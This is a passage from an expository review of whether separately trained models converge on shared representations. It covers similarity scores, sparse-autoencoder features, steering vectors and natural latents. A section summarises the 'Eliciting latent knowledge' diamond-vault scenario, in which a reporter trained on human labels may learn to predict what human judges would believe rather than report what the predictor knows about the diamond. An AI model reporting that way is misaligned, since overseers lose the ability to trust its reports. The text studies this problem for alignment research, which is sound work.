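The amount of data about each item may also matter. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search, and found that their representations agreed more for common words than for rare ones. The pattern fitted an error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, as in ordinary statistical sampling, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the error. Adding a new source to a training corpus may therefore do little to determine how a model represents a concept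 that the source rarely mentions.

Training on a shared task can make models more alike even without training across many environments. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in simulated environments, such as a maze or a table with a rope on it. All the networks had the same design but received their images through different frozen vision models. The researchers trained a separate network for each combination of environment and vision model, and used one based on DINOv2 as the reference.

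Over ten rounds of training, networks based on two other transformer vision models became more similar to the reference in most of the five environments. The similarity scores usually dropped between the vision models and the networks' first round of training, then often rose again, so the networks did not simply inherit their similarity from the vision models. In several cases, Li and colleagues could also connect part of one trained network to part of another through a small adapter with only a limited loss in planning performance.

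A network based on ResNet, an older type of vision model, stayed different from the reference. It was also the worst planner in four of the five environments, so its architecture may not be the only cause of the difference. These results show that learning to predict the same world can lead networks to represent inputs more similarly, but each network learned to predict only one small world.

In some cases, no amount of data makes separately trained models represent inputs alike. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Many different internal representations reconstruct the input equally well, and without any penalty on the weights, the one a network learns depends on its random starting values. Without that penalty, none of 48 pairs of runs met the criterion for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite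 sample size, and none of 500 pairs met it with unlimited data. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples. Representations learned with weight decay can still differ by a rotation, but rotations don't affect any of these measures.

Broad training is therefore a plausible cause of agreement between models' representations, and the experiment with cities described earlier supports this in a small-scale setting. The studies of large models do not separate the effect of breadth from the effects of model size, skill, shared data and a shared task.

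### Galaxies and their physical properties

Astronomy allows a stricter test, because researchers know many of the physical properties behind the images. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave images of galaxies from different telescopes to 11 families of models, most of them trained on ordinary pictures. They then used linear probes to predict each galaxy's mass, star formation rate and redshift, which indicates its distance from Earth.

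Larger models generally supported better predictions, but in the PaliGemma family, enlarging the language part while keeping the same vision part did not improve them. The neighbour score rose with the accuracy of the predictions, even between images and spectra (which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength), but CKA did not.

A model may arrange galaxies similarly across instruments without encoding their properties in the same way. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on galaxies observed by more than one instrument. All 139 comparisons showed more local agreement than chance in at least one layer. Larger models' representations were no more similar across instruments than smaller models' once width and architecture family were accounted for.

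They then trained linear probes to predict redshift from the model's representations of images from one survey, and applied them to images of the same galaxies from another. Within a single survey, the probes explained about half of the variation in redshift, with an average R² of 0.50. Across surveys, R² was negative in all 31 comparisons, with a median of −1.43, which means the predictions were worse than giving every galaxy the average redshift. All 31 comparisons had significant neighbour agreement.

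A rotation can cause this. Suppose redshift is the first coordinate of the representation for one survey and the second coordinate for the other. If the representations are otherwise the same, each galaxy has the same neighbours in both, but a probe that reads the first coordinate gives the wrong answer for the second survey. An adapter fitted to matching pairs of galaxies could correct the rotation. The probe's failure therefore shows that the two representations do not share a direction for redshift, but it does not show that the information is missing.

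Neighbour agreement was also a poor way to choose a layer. Duraphe and colleagues chose the layer where the representations of the same galaxy in two surveys matched best, and compared it with the layer that best predicted a physical property. In all eight comparisons, the layer chosen by similarity gave worse predictions, with R² lower by 0.06 to 3.62.

*Gestalt* (Smith, 2026) combined the representations of 22 models into one. For galaxies, the combination did better than every individual model on 19 of 21 measures, and it improved as the models became more varied in architecture. The models had evidently not converged completely. They may hold different information, or each may hold a noisy version of the same information, with the combination averaging out the noise.

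### What a similarity score can establish

The scores in these studies are most relevant to statistical identifiability, which is whether separate models reach the same representation. Even a perfect score leaves a large ambiguity. If the neighbour score is 1, the same inputs are close together in each model, but their distances and coordinates may differ. If CKA is 1, the representations may still have different axes.

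A perfect score also can't show that a representation matches the causes of the data. In the earlier example of two voices, the sum a + b and the difference a − b are just the original pair rotated, reflected and enlarged. CKA and the neighbour score between the two pairs are therefore both exactly 1, although only one pair separates the speakers. The scores are even less able to show that a representation matches human concepts, since two models that both treat a radio as a person would match each other perfectly.

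A low CKA score also does not prove that two models have different concepts. Suppose one model's representation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and another model's is identical except that one coordinate is multiplied by 100. CKA falls to about 0.10, but the representations differ only by an invertible linear map, so linear classifiers can recover the same concepts from both.

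## Whether models agree on individual concepts

A high CKA score is just as inconclusive about single concepts. Suppose one model's representation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, and another model's has only the first 99 of them. Their CKA is still 0.995. If the missing coordinate recorded whether a statement was honest, a monitor could read honesty from the first model but not from the second. To find out whether models share a concept, researchers must first identify it inside each model, and their methods can give several answers even for a single model.

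### Splitting activations into features

Individual neurons are poor candidates for concepts, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of another model. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z₁, z₂, …, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

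h ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢeᵢ,

where b is a constant vector and each eᵢ is a fixed direction. A number zᵢ together with its direction eᵢ is a feature. In the common TopK design, only the k largest numbers stay nonzero for each activation. People (or other language models) then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as texts containing "often" or "sometimes".

Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features this way and then check safety properties, such as that the model never lies. This assumes there is one correct list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this assumption by training sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted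 a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees).

Two runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. A smaller autoencoder on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent, and about 35 per cent of its features appeared in none of eight further runs. Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

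These percentages depend heavily on the setup. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1 to 3.9 per cent of features matched across seeds when two matching features had to be each other's nearest neighbour, though it also used different models and autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training and less with larger autoencoders. Overlap was also higher for autoencoders that penalize the size of the numbers zᵢ instead of keeping a fixed number of them.

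### Ambiguity in the tool and in the model

All these comparisons use the same language model, so differences between models cannot explain the disagreement. The disagreement also limits what we can learn by using sparse autoencoders to compare two different models. If two sparse autoencoders trained on one model share only 30 per cent of their features, a 30 per cent overlap between two models would be no evidence that the models differ.

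Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima where training can stop. Better optimization could help if some of those optima are worse than others, but not if several sets of features describe the activations equally well. For example, suppose the activations in some plane fill a disc evenly. Three features pointing from the centre at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reconstruct every point, using at most two features at a time. Three features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees do this just as well. Every feature in one set is at least 60 degrees from every feature in the other, so none of them match.

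Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this kind of ambiguity. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About half the features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5 per cent. Although the unstable features rarely reappeared individually, together they spanned similar directions from run to run. This agreement is looser than it may sound, because the unstable features had an effective dimension of around 60 per cent of the activation space.

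Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a simulation that the mechanism can produce such results. They built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the autoencoders found the region containing them.

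Removing unstable features also changed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing features and rebuilding the activations from those that remained. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features' labels mostly concerned surface details such as parts of words, capital letters and punctuation, whereas the stable features' labels more often concerned phrases, grammatical roles and broader groups of meanings. So the 30 per cent figure probably understates how much of the information that affects predictions is reproducible.

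A control experiment suggests that the stable features come partly from what GPT-2 has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, nearly all the stability disappeared, even though an automated labelling method still gave many features convincing descriptions. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned.

But the choice of autoencoder also affects stability. At about the same sparsity, 52 per cent of features were stable with the TopK design and 81 per cent with a design that penalizes the size of the numbers. The more stable design explained 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. Stability alone does not show that a method has found the right features, as the example of the two voices illustrated.

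### Training the autoencoder on more data

Training autoencoders on more activations helps them learn the same features, but does not guarantee it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the percentage of features shared with the reference for two autoencoder designs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose.

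| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with a size penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

At 25 million tokens, the autoencoders already reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that individual features will recur. In one loosely matched pair, the feature from the smaller sample responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while the reference feature responded to mathematical expressions and computer code.

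Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features converge as the data grow, but only if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. In the disc example, the second condition fails for any amount of data. Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent.

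Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the number of features allowed to be active at once can affect stability more than the data does. After a billion tokens, 64 per cent of features were stable across three runs when the limit was 64, and 56 per cent when it was 128. When the limit was 256, only 3 per cent were stable, partly because most features had almost stopped activating.

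Features with many close neighbours recurred more often than others, although Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable because a crowded region seems to offer more interchangeable choices. Matched features were usually active on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the matches were not just chance similarities in direction. The higher recurrence of crowded features complicates the explanation based on shared planes, although a region can contain many dimensions without being crowded.

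None of these experiments varies the language model's training data, so they do not test whether training on more varied sources would give it more clearly defined features.

### Why many steering vectors have the same effect

Another way to identify a concept is by its effect on behaviour, using a steering vector like the one that made LLaMA more truthful. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the later layers calculate the formality of the answer as h₁ + h₂. Adding the steering vector (2, 0) raises formality by 2. Adding (0, 2), which is at right angles to (2, 0), has the same effect, as does adding (5, −3). Any two of these vectors differ by a multiple of (1, −1), which doesn't affect formality because the two changes cancel.

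*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalizes this argument. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes how each output responds to each activation. The directions it maps to zero form its null space, and adding any of them to a steering vector leaves the outputs unchanged. If there is even one such direction, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect.

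It is less clear that large language models have such a null space. A typical model scores tens of thousands of tokens but has only a few thousand activations per layer, so every direction could affect at least one score. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most directions have almost no effect, because the activations they collected from Llama-3.1-8B varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But this doesn't show that later layers ignore the remaining directions, since a model could be very sensitive to a direction in which its activations rarely move.

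They also tested steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in two models, using classifiers to score the answers. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector changed the scores by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. In one case, two methods of extracting a sentiment vector gave directions 123 degrees apart, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

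The added directions did affect the models' other outputs. For truthfulness in Qwen2.5-3B, steering moved the next-token scores by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular direction of the same length moved them by another 118, so the two interventions were far from equivalent. The experiments support the weaker conclusion that a single measure of behaviour cannot determine a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, which the formality example also illustrates.

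### What would make a steering vector unique

Measuring more outputs can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the later layers also calculate politeness as h₁ − h₂, and we require a steering vector to raise formality by 2 without changing politeness. Only (1, 1) does this. With d activations, we would need to specify the effect on d independent outputs. The theorem about a language model's last layer has the same kind of condition.

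Varied contexts could help too. If formality is h₁ + h₂ for letters but h₁ + 3h₂ for news reports, only adding (2, 0) to (h₁, h₂) raises it by 2 in both. As with environments, more contexts help only if they differ in this way. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering on new topics and genres, and most differences between vectors remained small or moderate. For truthfulness and agreeableness, however, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations on the original kind of prompts. They attribute this to noisy classifiers.

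Choosing the shortest vector would also give a unique answer here, (1, 1), but that answer depends on the units. If we doubled the scale of h₂ and halved its weight, the shortest vector would correspond to (1.6, 0.4) in the original units. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest requiring independence, sparsity or invariance instead, but do not test whether these would work. Sparsity alone would not give a unique answer in the formality example, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have one nonzero activation.

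### Reading a concept and changing it

Even if there were only one method for each purpose, the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for changing behaviour. Suppose the average activations (h₁, h₂) for true and false statements differ by (1, 1), but within each group h₁ has variance 9 and h₂ has variance 1. The best linear detector has weights proportional to (1/9, 1), because h₁ is noisier. Adding that direction to a false statement's activations would change h₁ only a ninth as much as h₂, even though the average difference between true and false statements is the same in both.

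In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a range of directions between the noise-adjusted detector and the plain difference of averages in three language models from different families. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for detection was.

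The size of the gap depended on the concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best detector had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering with the difference of averages. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, though this seems to be largely because the experiment used different texts for detection and steering. A developer who finds an accurate truthfulness probe therefore can't assume that adding its direction will make the model more truthful.

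### Incompatible explanations of a small network

Sometimes researchers want to know what calculation a network performs with a concept, as well as where the concept is. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests allow only one explanation of the calculation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to calculate XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then combine the results.

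The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search all its subnetworks, or circuits. They found 85 that calculated XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places in the network that could carry out their steps. To pass the causal test, changing a step in the algorithm had to affect the output in the same way as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 successful mappings in total, so the tests could not determine which algorithm the network used or where in the network it ran.

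Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models are very different from these networks, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

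In one experiment, they trained networks of a fixed size to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of valid explanations fell significantly as they added tasks, but only up to four tasks. Task diversity can therefore narrow down the explanations of a network, as premise 2 suggests, but here it stopped helping while more than one remained.

### Carrying concepts from one model to another

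There is also evidence that models share individual concepts. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used ordinary text to fit linear maps with a constant shift between smaller and larger models of the same family. A probe trained on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and transferred through such a map to the 160-million-parameter version was about as accurate as a probe trained directly on the larger model.

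Steering vectors transferred less consistently. When Chen and colleagues transferred vectors that make a model answer in a particular language, some worked nearly as well as the receiving model's own vectors and others hardly worked at all. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred more consistently than features for meaning, which tended to transfer either well or badly. A single figure for agreement between two models would not show these differences.

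Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap between probing and steering when they transferred probes and steering vectors between models from different families. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91 per cent of its above-chance performance, while a transferred steering vector had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. Steering lost more in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine were inconclusive under criteria they had set in advance.

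The two kinds of direction also need different rules for transfer between models. If the second model doubles h₁, a change of (1, 1) in the first model becomes (2, 1) in the second, but a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same score. The same rule works for both only if the models differ by a rotation, apart from overall scale.

Rotations are often enough in practice. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) used a rotation to connect a labelled set of sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B to other language models. It used a feature for chess terms to find parts of three Llama models that respond to chess writing, and used translated concepts to steer a model's answers. This method could save the work of labelling each new model separately, but it carries over whatever division into features the first autoencoder happened to learn.

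### One rotation between language and vision models

The strongest evidence of this kind comes from Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They give every word a direction inside a model by asking which small change to the activations would most increase the model's tendency to produce that word. To calculate it, they average the Jacobian over many contexts to get a matrix J, then compute

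v = Jᵀu,

where u is the word's vector in the final layer. In the formality example, the corresponding direction is (1, 1), because each activation contributes equally to the score. The method therefore selects one direction where a test of behaviour alone would accept infinitely many.

That direction still depends on the model's internal coordinates, but Murphy and Brostow point out that many language models restrict the choice of coordinates. These models divide the activation vector by its length before each block of calculations. Suppose another version of the model doubled h₁ and a later layer halved it again. After normalization and halving, the activation (3, 4) would be 69 per cent of its size in the original model, and (4, 3) would be 59 per cent, so no fixed later layer could correct both. A fixed layer can exactly undo only rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale. This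 restriction fixes the angles within one model, but it does not force two separately trained models to have the same angles.

Murphy and Brostow first measured whether models agree on individual concepts. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the directions for 1,456 words across 23 language models from five families. In the later layers, CKA averaged 0.78 between models from different families. The words' final-layer vectors alone gave 0.64, so the calculations before the final layer add to the agreement. When they replaced the trained blocks with random ones but kept the final-layer vectors, CKA was 0.57.

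They then tested whether the directions have the same effects in different models. For each pair of language models, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. Steering a model towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor", so they compared the transferred direction's effects on about 2,500 other words with those of the receiving model's own direction. The correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the later layers. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation's correlations were about 92 per cent as high.

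The rotation also worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in a language model trained only on text, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they added it to one half of an image showing two dogs, Qwen3-VL reported an elephant in that half and a dog in the other. Across four source models and 24 pairs of objects that they had not used to fit the rotation, Qwen3-VL named the new object in the altered half in 92 per cent of tests, compared with 0.05 per cent without this change.

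Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, which could explain the match, so Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers trained without any text. Directions transferred both ways for all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model, but with only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. Closely related classes rose about two-thirds as much as the target class. The target rose more than any of these classes in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance. Much of what transferred was therefore a broad category, such as a kind of animal, rather than the specific concept.

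The method also works only for concepts that have a name in the model's output. Murphy and Brostow mainly tested single words and classes of objects, and they needed matching names in both models to fit the rotation. Image models trained without such labels did not show the same agreement, although their activations resembled those of language models. Even when a concept has a name, as honesty does, a direction that makes a model more likely to write "honest" need not track whether its own statements are honest.

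## Whether a shared representation has the meaning people give it

Premise 4 is that the concepts good models share include the human concepts needed for alignment. If a direction for "dog" works in several models, the models have something in common, but the direction may still represent something other than what people mean by "dog".

### Two concepts that fit the same cases

Philosophers of mind call this difficulty the disjunction problem. Jerry Fodor raised it in 1984 against theories on which a mental state means whatever causes it. Suppose a state in a person's brain occurs whenever they see a dog, and also when they see a fox in poor light. Such theories have difficulty explaining why the state means "dog", so that the person is mistaken about the fox, rather than "dog or fox in poor light", which would make them right both times. They also have difficulty explaining why the state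 means the dog and not the dog's image on the retina, which precedes the state every time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, none of the proposed solutions is generally accepted.

Training data also cannot determine which of two concepts a classifier learns if both apply to exactly the same training examples. A classifier that is right about one is right about the other, so the training loss does not favour either. Landau and Keren (2026) make this point against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. A high similarity score between two models does not show which concept they share, as with the two models that both treat a radio as a person.

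A new environment helps if it includes cases that fit one of the two concepts but not the other. Correctly labelled photographs of foxes in poor light would rule out "dog or fox". This requires that such photographs exist and that someone can label them correctly. For some concepts that matter to alignment, labelling is the harder requirement to meet.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor receives the start of a video from the vault's camera and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the video still showed a diamond, because of a fake or a hacked camera. To predict the video correctly then, the predictor must in some form represent that the video is misleading. The developers therefore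 train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can train the reporter only on cases they can judge, and these cases don't distinguish between two very different reporters. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's information about the diamond and expresses it in human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. When the people who supply the labels are right, both give the same answers and have the same loss. They disagree when people can't detect a theft, which is when the answer matters most.

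Labelling errors make the problem worse. If people misjudge 50 of 10,000 training cases, the direct translator's answers differ from 50 labels while the human simulator's match them all, so training favours the simulator.

Broader pretraining would not remove this ambiguity, because the predictor already distinguishes a real diamond from the appearance of one. Even if its representation matched the causes of the video perfectly, the reporter's answers could still be about either the real diamond or the appearance of one.

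Christiano and colleagues consider several richer sources of labels:

| Who supplies the labels | Reporter this rules out | Reporter that still fits |
|---|---|---|
| People who watch the video | One that is wrong about visible thefts | A simulation of those people |
| The person who planned the tampering | A simulation of an ordinary observer | A simulation of someone who checks every trick people could think of |
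| People whose knowledge AI assistants have extended | A simulation limited to present human knowledge | A simulation of the best-informed people the assistants can produce |

In the second case, suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that people could discover. The vault's operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator's label is correct, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets this example wrong. A reporter that checks all hundred flaws gets it right, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

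Another proposal is that people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the video. That model might have no variable for the diamond, and then people could use it to label only the video.

Available environments can therefore distinguish "the diamond is there" from "the camera shows a diamond", as long as someone fakes the picture and records that they did. They can't distinguish "the diamond is there" from "the diamond is there as far as the best available judge can tell", because that judge supplies the labels. Extra sensors and better-informed judges make these two agree in more cases, but the two still differ when a thief can fool the new sensors and judges as well.

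Something other than the data must then favour the direct translator, much as the identifiability theorems need assumptions about the model. A penalty on complexity might do this, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while translation could become more complicated as the predictor grows, especially if the predictor describes the vault in terms of atoms.

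Another idea is to penalize reporters that rely on the last steps of the predictor's calculation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated that a theft occurs, whereas the simulator needs the later calculation of what the video will show. The penalty fails if a thief first fakes the video and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice, because what people will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate is.

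Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a method fails, so their examples do not show that failure is likely. They are unsure which reporter ordinary training would find.

### Natural latents

If the world has only a few good summaries, a capable predictor might have an obvious counterpart to the human concept of a diamond, and the direct translator would be simple. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis raises this possibility. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize part of the hypothesis by asking when one learner can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another learner's.

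They divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, neither part tells us anything more about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Temperature nearly meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. We can find the temperature by measuring either region. Once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about how the molecules move in one region from how they move in the other.

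Suppose one learner, Alice, uses a natural latent, and another, Bob, uses any latent that satisfies mediation for the same two parts. The theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, because Bob's latent must contain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, and Alice's latent is something they have in common. Bob's latent may contain much more than the temperature, but its value is enough to work out the temperature. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

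Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents offer this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem allows for small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch is nearly always enough to tell which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

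The guarantee assumes that both learners make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, agree on how to divide the observations, and have latent variables that explain everything the two parts share. An ordinary neural network may not contain such a variable, and in some cases no natural latent exists. The heights of two siblings are correlated, for example, but neither height is enough to determine the genes and upbringing that explain the correlation. Even where a translation exists, it may be a complicated function that no linear probe could find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the learners would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

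Natural latents also do not automatically solve the diamond problem. Let X₁ and X₂ be pictures from two cameras that always agree on whether they show a diamond and otherwise have nothing in common. Whether the pictures show a diamond is then a natural latent, but whether the diamond is really there is not, because neither picture reveals tampering that affects both.

If tampering accounts for 1 per cent of the cases in which the cameras show a diamond, the uncertainty in those cases about whether the diamond is really there is only 0.08 bits. By this measure, a diamond on camera and a diamond in the room are almost interchangeable, even though every case in which they differ is a theft. Which concept is natural depends on what the learners observe. If they also observed the weight on the pedestal, for example, the real diamond could be a better candidate.

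### Convergence on the world or on human data

Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do most of the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell take this as evidence for shared concepts. They also cite interpretable features in neural networks and the similarities that Huh and colleagues measured.

Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis replied in 2026 that models may converge because of where their data come from. Most cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, people point them at things they find interesting, and people write about the world in categories they already use. A vision model and a language model could represent cars similarly because people photograph and write about cars in related ways. Adding satellite pictures and medical scans would widen the range of data, but people also designed the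 instruments that produce these images and chose what to measure.

The critics' second objection is that good abstractions may differ from one physical regime to another. Treating light as rays works well for designing a window but fails at the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool, where rays bunch together and the theory predicts infinite brightness. Even temperature corresponds to different microscopic quantities in a gas of molecules and in radiation. Training on data from every scale might therefore produce different concepts for different regimes instead of a single set. This objection is stronger against one universal representation than against natural latents, which are always relative to particular observations and could differ between regimes.

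One reply is that alignment requires human concepts rather than those of an ideal physics, and human data are full of human concepts. On this view, it is good if models agree with one another because they all learned from people. This seems right for current models, but it relies on how developers train models today instead of a supposed fact about the world. Systems that learn mainly from simulations, scientific instruments or their own experience could move away from human concepts. Human data also record both how things are and how they look to people, so the reply does not help with the diamond.

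Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a representation does. In theories associated with the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea, a state's content depends on its function, including how other parts of the system use it to succeed. This could explain why a state means "dog" even though a fox sometimes triggers it, if the system succeeded by treating the animal as a dog. But a reporter trained to agree with human judges succeeds equally well by tracking the diamond or the judges' beliefs, so function may be ambiguous here too.

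### Agreement that breaks under optimization

A more modest alternative, the convergent abstraction hypothesis, is that learners may arrive at similar concepts when they have similar data, tasks and constraints, and stop agreeing when any of these changes. In the same way, sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both had to swim fast, despite having very different ancestors. On this view, convergence is real and useful, but it does not show that the concepts are features of the world that any mind would find.

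The main evidence comes from image classifiers, which usually label ordinary photographs of apples as people do. But a change too slight for people to notice can make a classifier label an apple a toaster with high confidence, and an image optimized to maximize the classifier's score for "apple" may not look like an apple to a person.

A simplified linear classifier shows how both can be true. Suppose it adds up 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01, up or down at random, typically moves the score by about 0.04 because most of the changes cancel. Matching each change to the sign of its weight raises the score by 15. Tests on ordinary images may never include anything like the second kind of change, but optimization selects for it.

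Researchers led by Stanislav Fort reduced this problem by giving a classifier several versions of each image at different resolutions and requiring consistent answers. Images optimized to fool this classifier made sense to people. The optimization turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white areas as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes. The human-like concepts therefore depended on a constraint in the model as well as on the photographs. This counts against the idea that varied data alone would be enough, although a defender of natural abstractions could say that the constraint helped the classifier find concepts that were already there.

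### Measured agreement with people

Psychologists often study concepts by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. More than 12,000 people have made 4.7 million such choices about the 1,854 everyday objects in the THINGS collection. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Du and colleagues collected similar judgements from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. They could summarize each set of judgements with 66 dimensions, many of which were easy to interpret, such as whether an object is related to animals. The models' dimensions agreed strongly with the human ones.

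*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* split each of 162 vision models' dimensions into the half that recurred most in other models and the half that recurred least. The more widely shared half predicted people's odd-one-out choices with 42 per cent accuracy and the other half with 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. People found no clear pattern in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4 per cent of the most shared.

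These results support premise 4 for everyday objects, though a five-point difference in accuracy is modest. The models were mostly built for tasks that people find useful, so we can't tell from this study whether they share these dimensions because of the world or because of their designers' interests.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison for language models. The researchers asked 77 models 35,000 questions each about which of two objects was more similar to a third, using a set of 128 objects. They used the answers to build a map of each model's concepts and compared it with a map based on human judgements.

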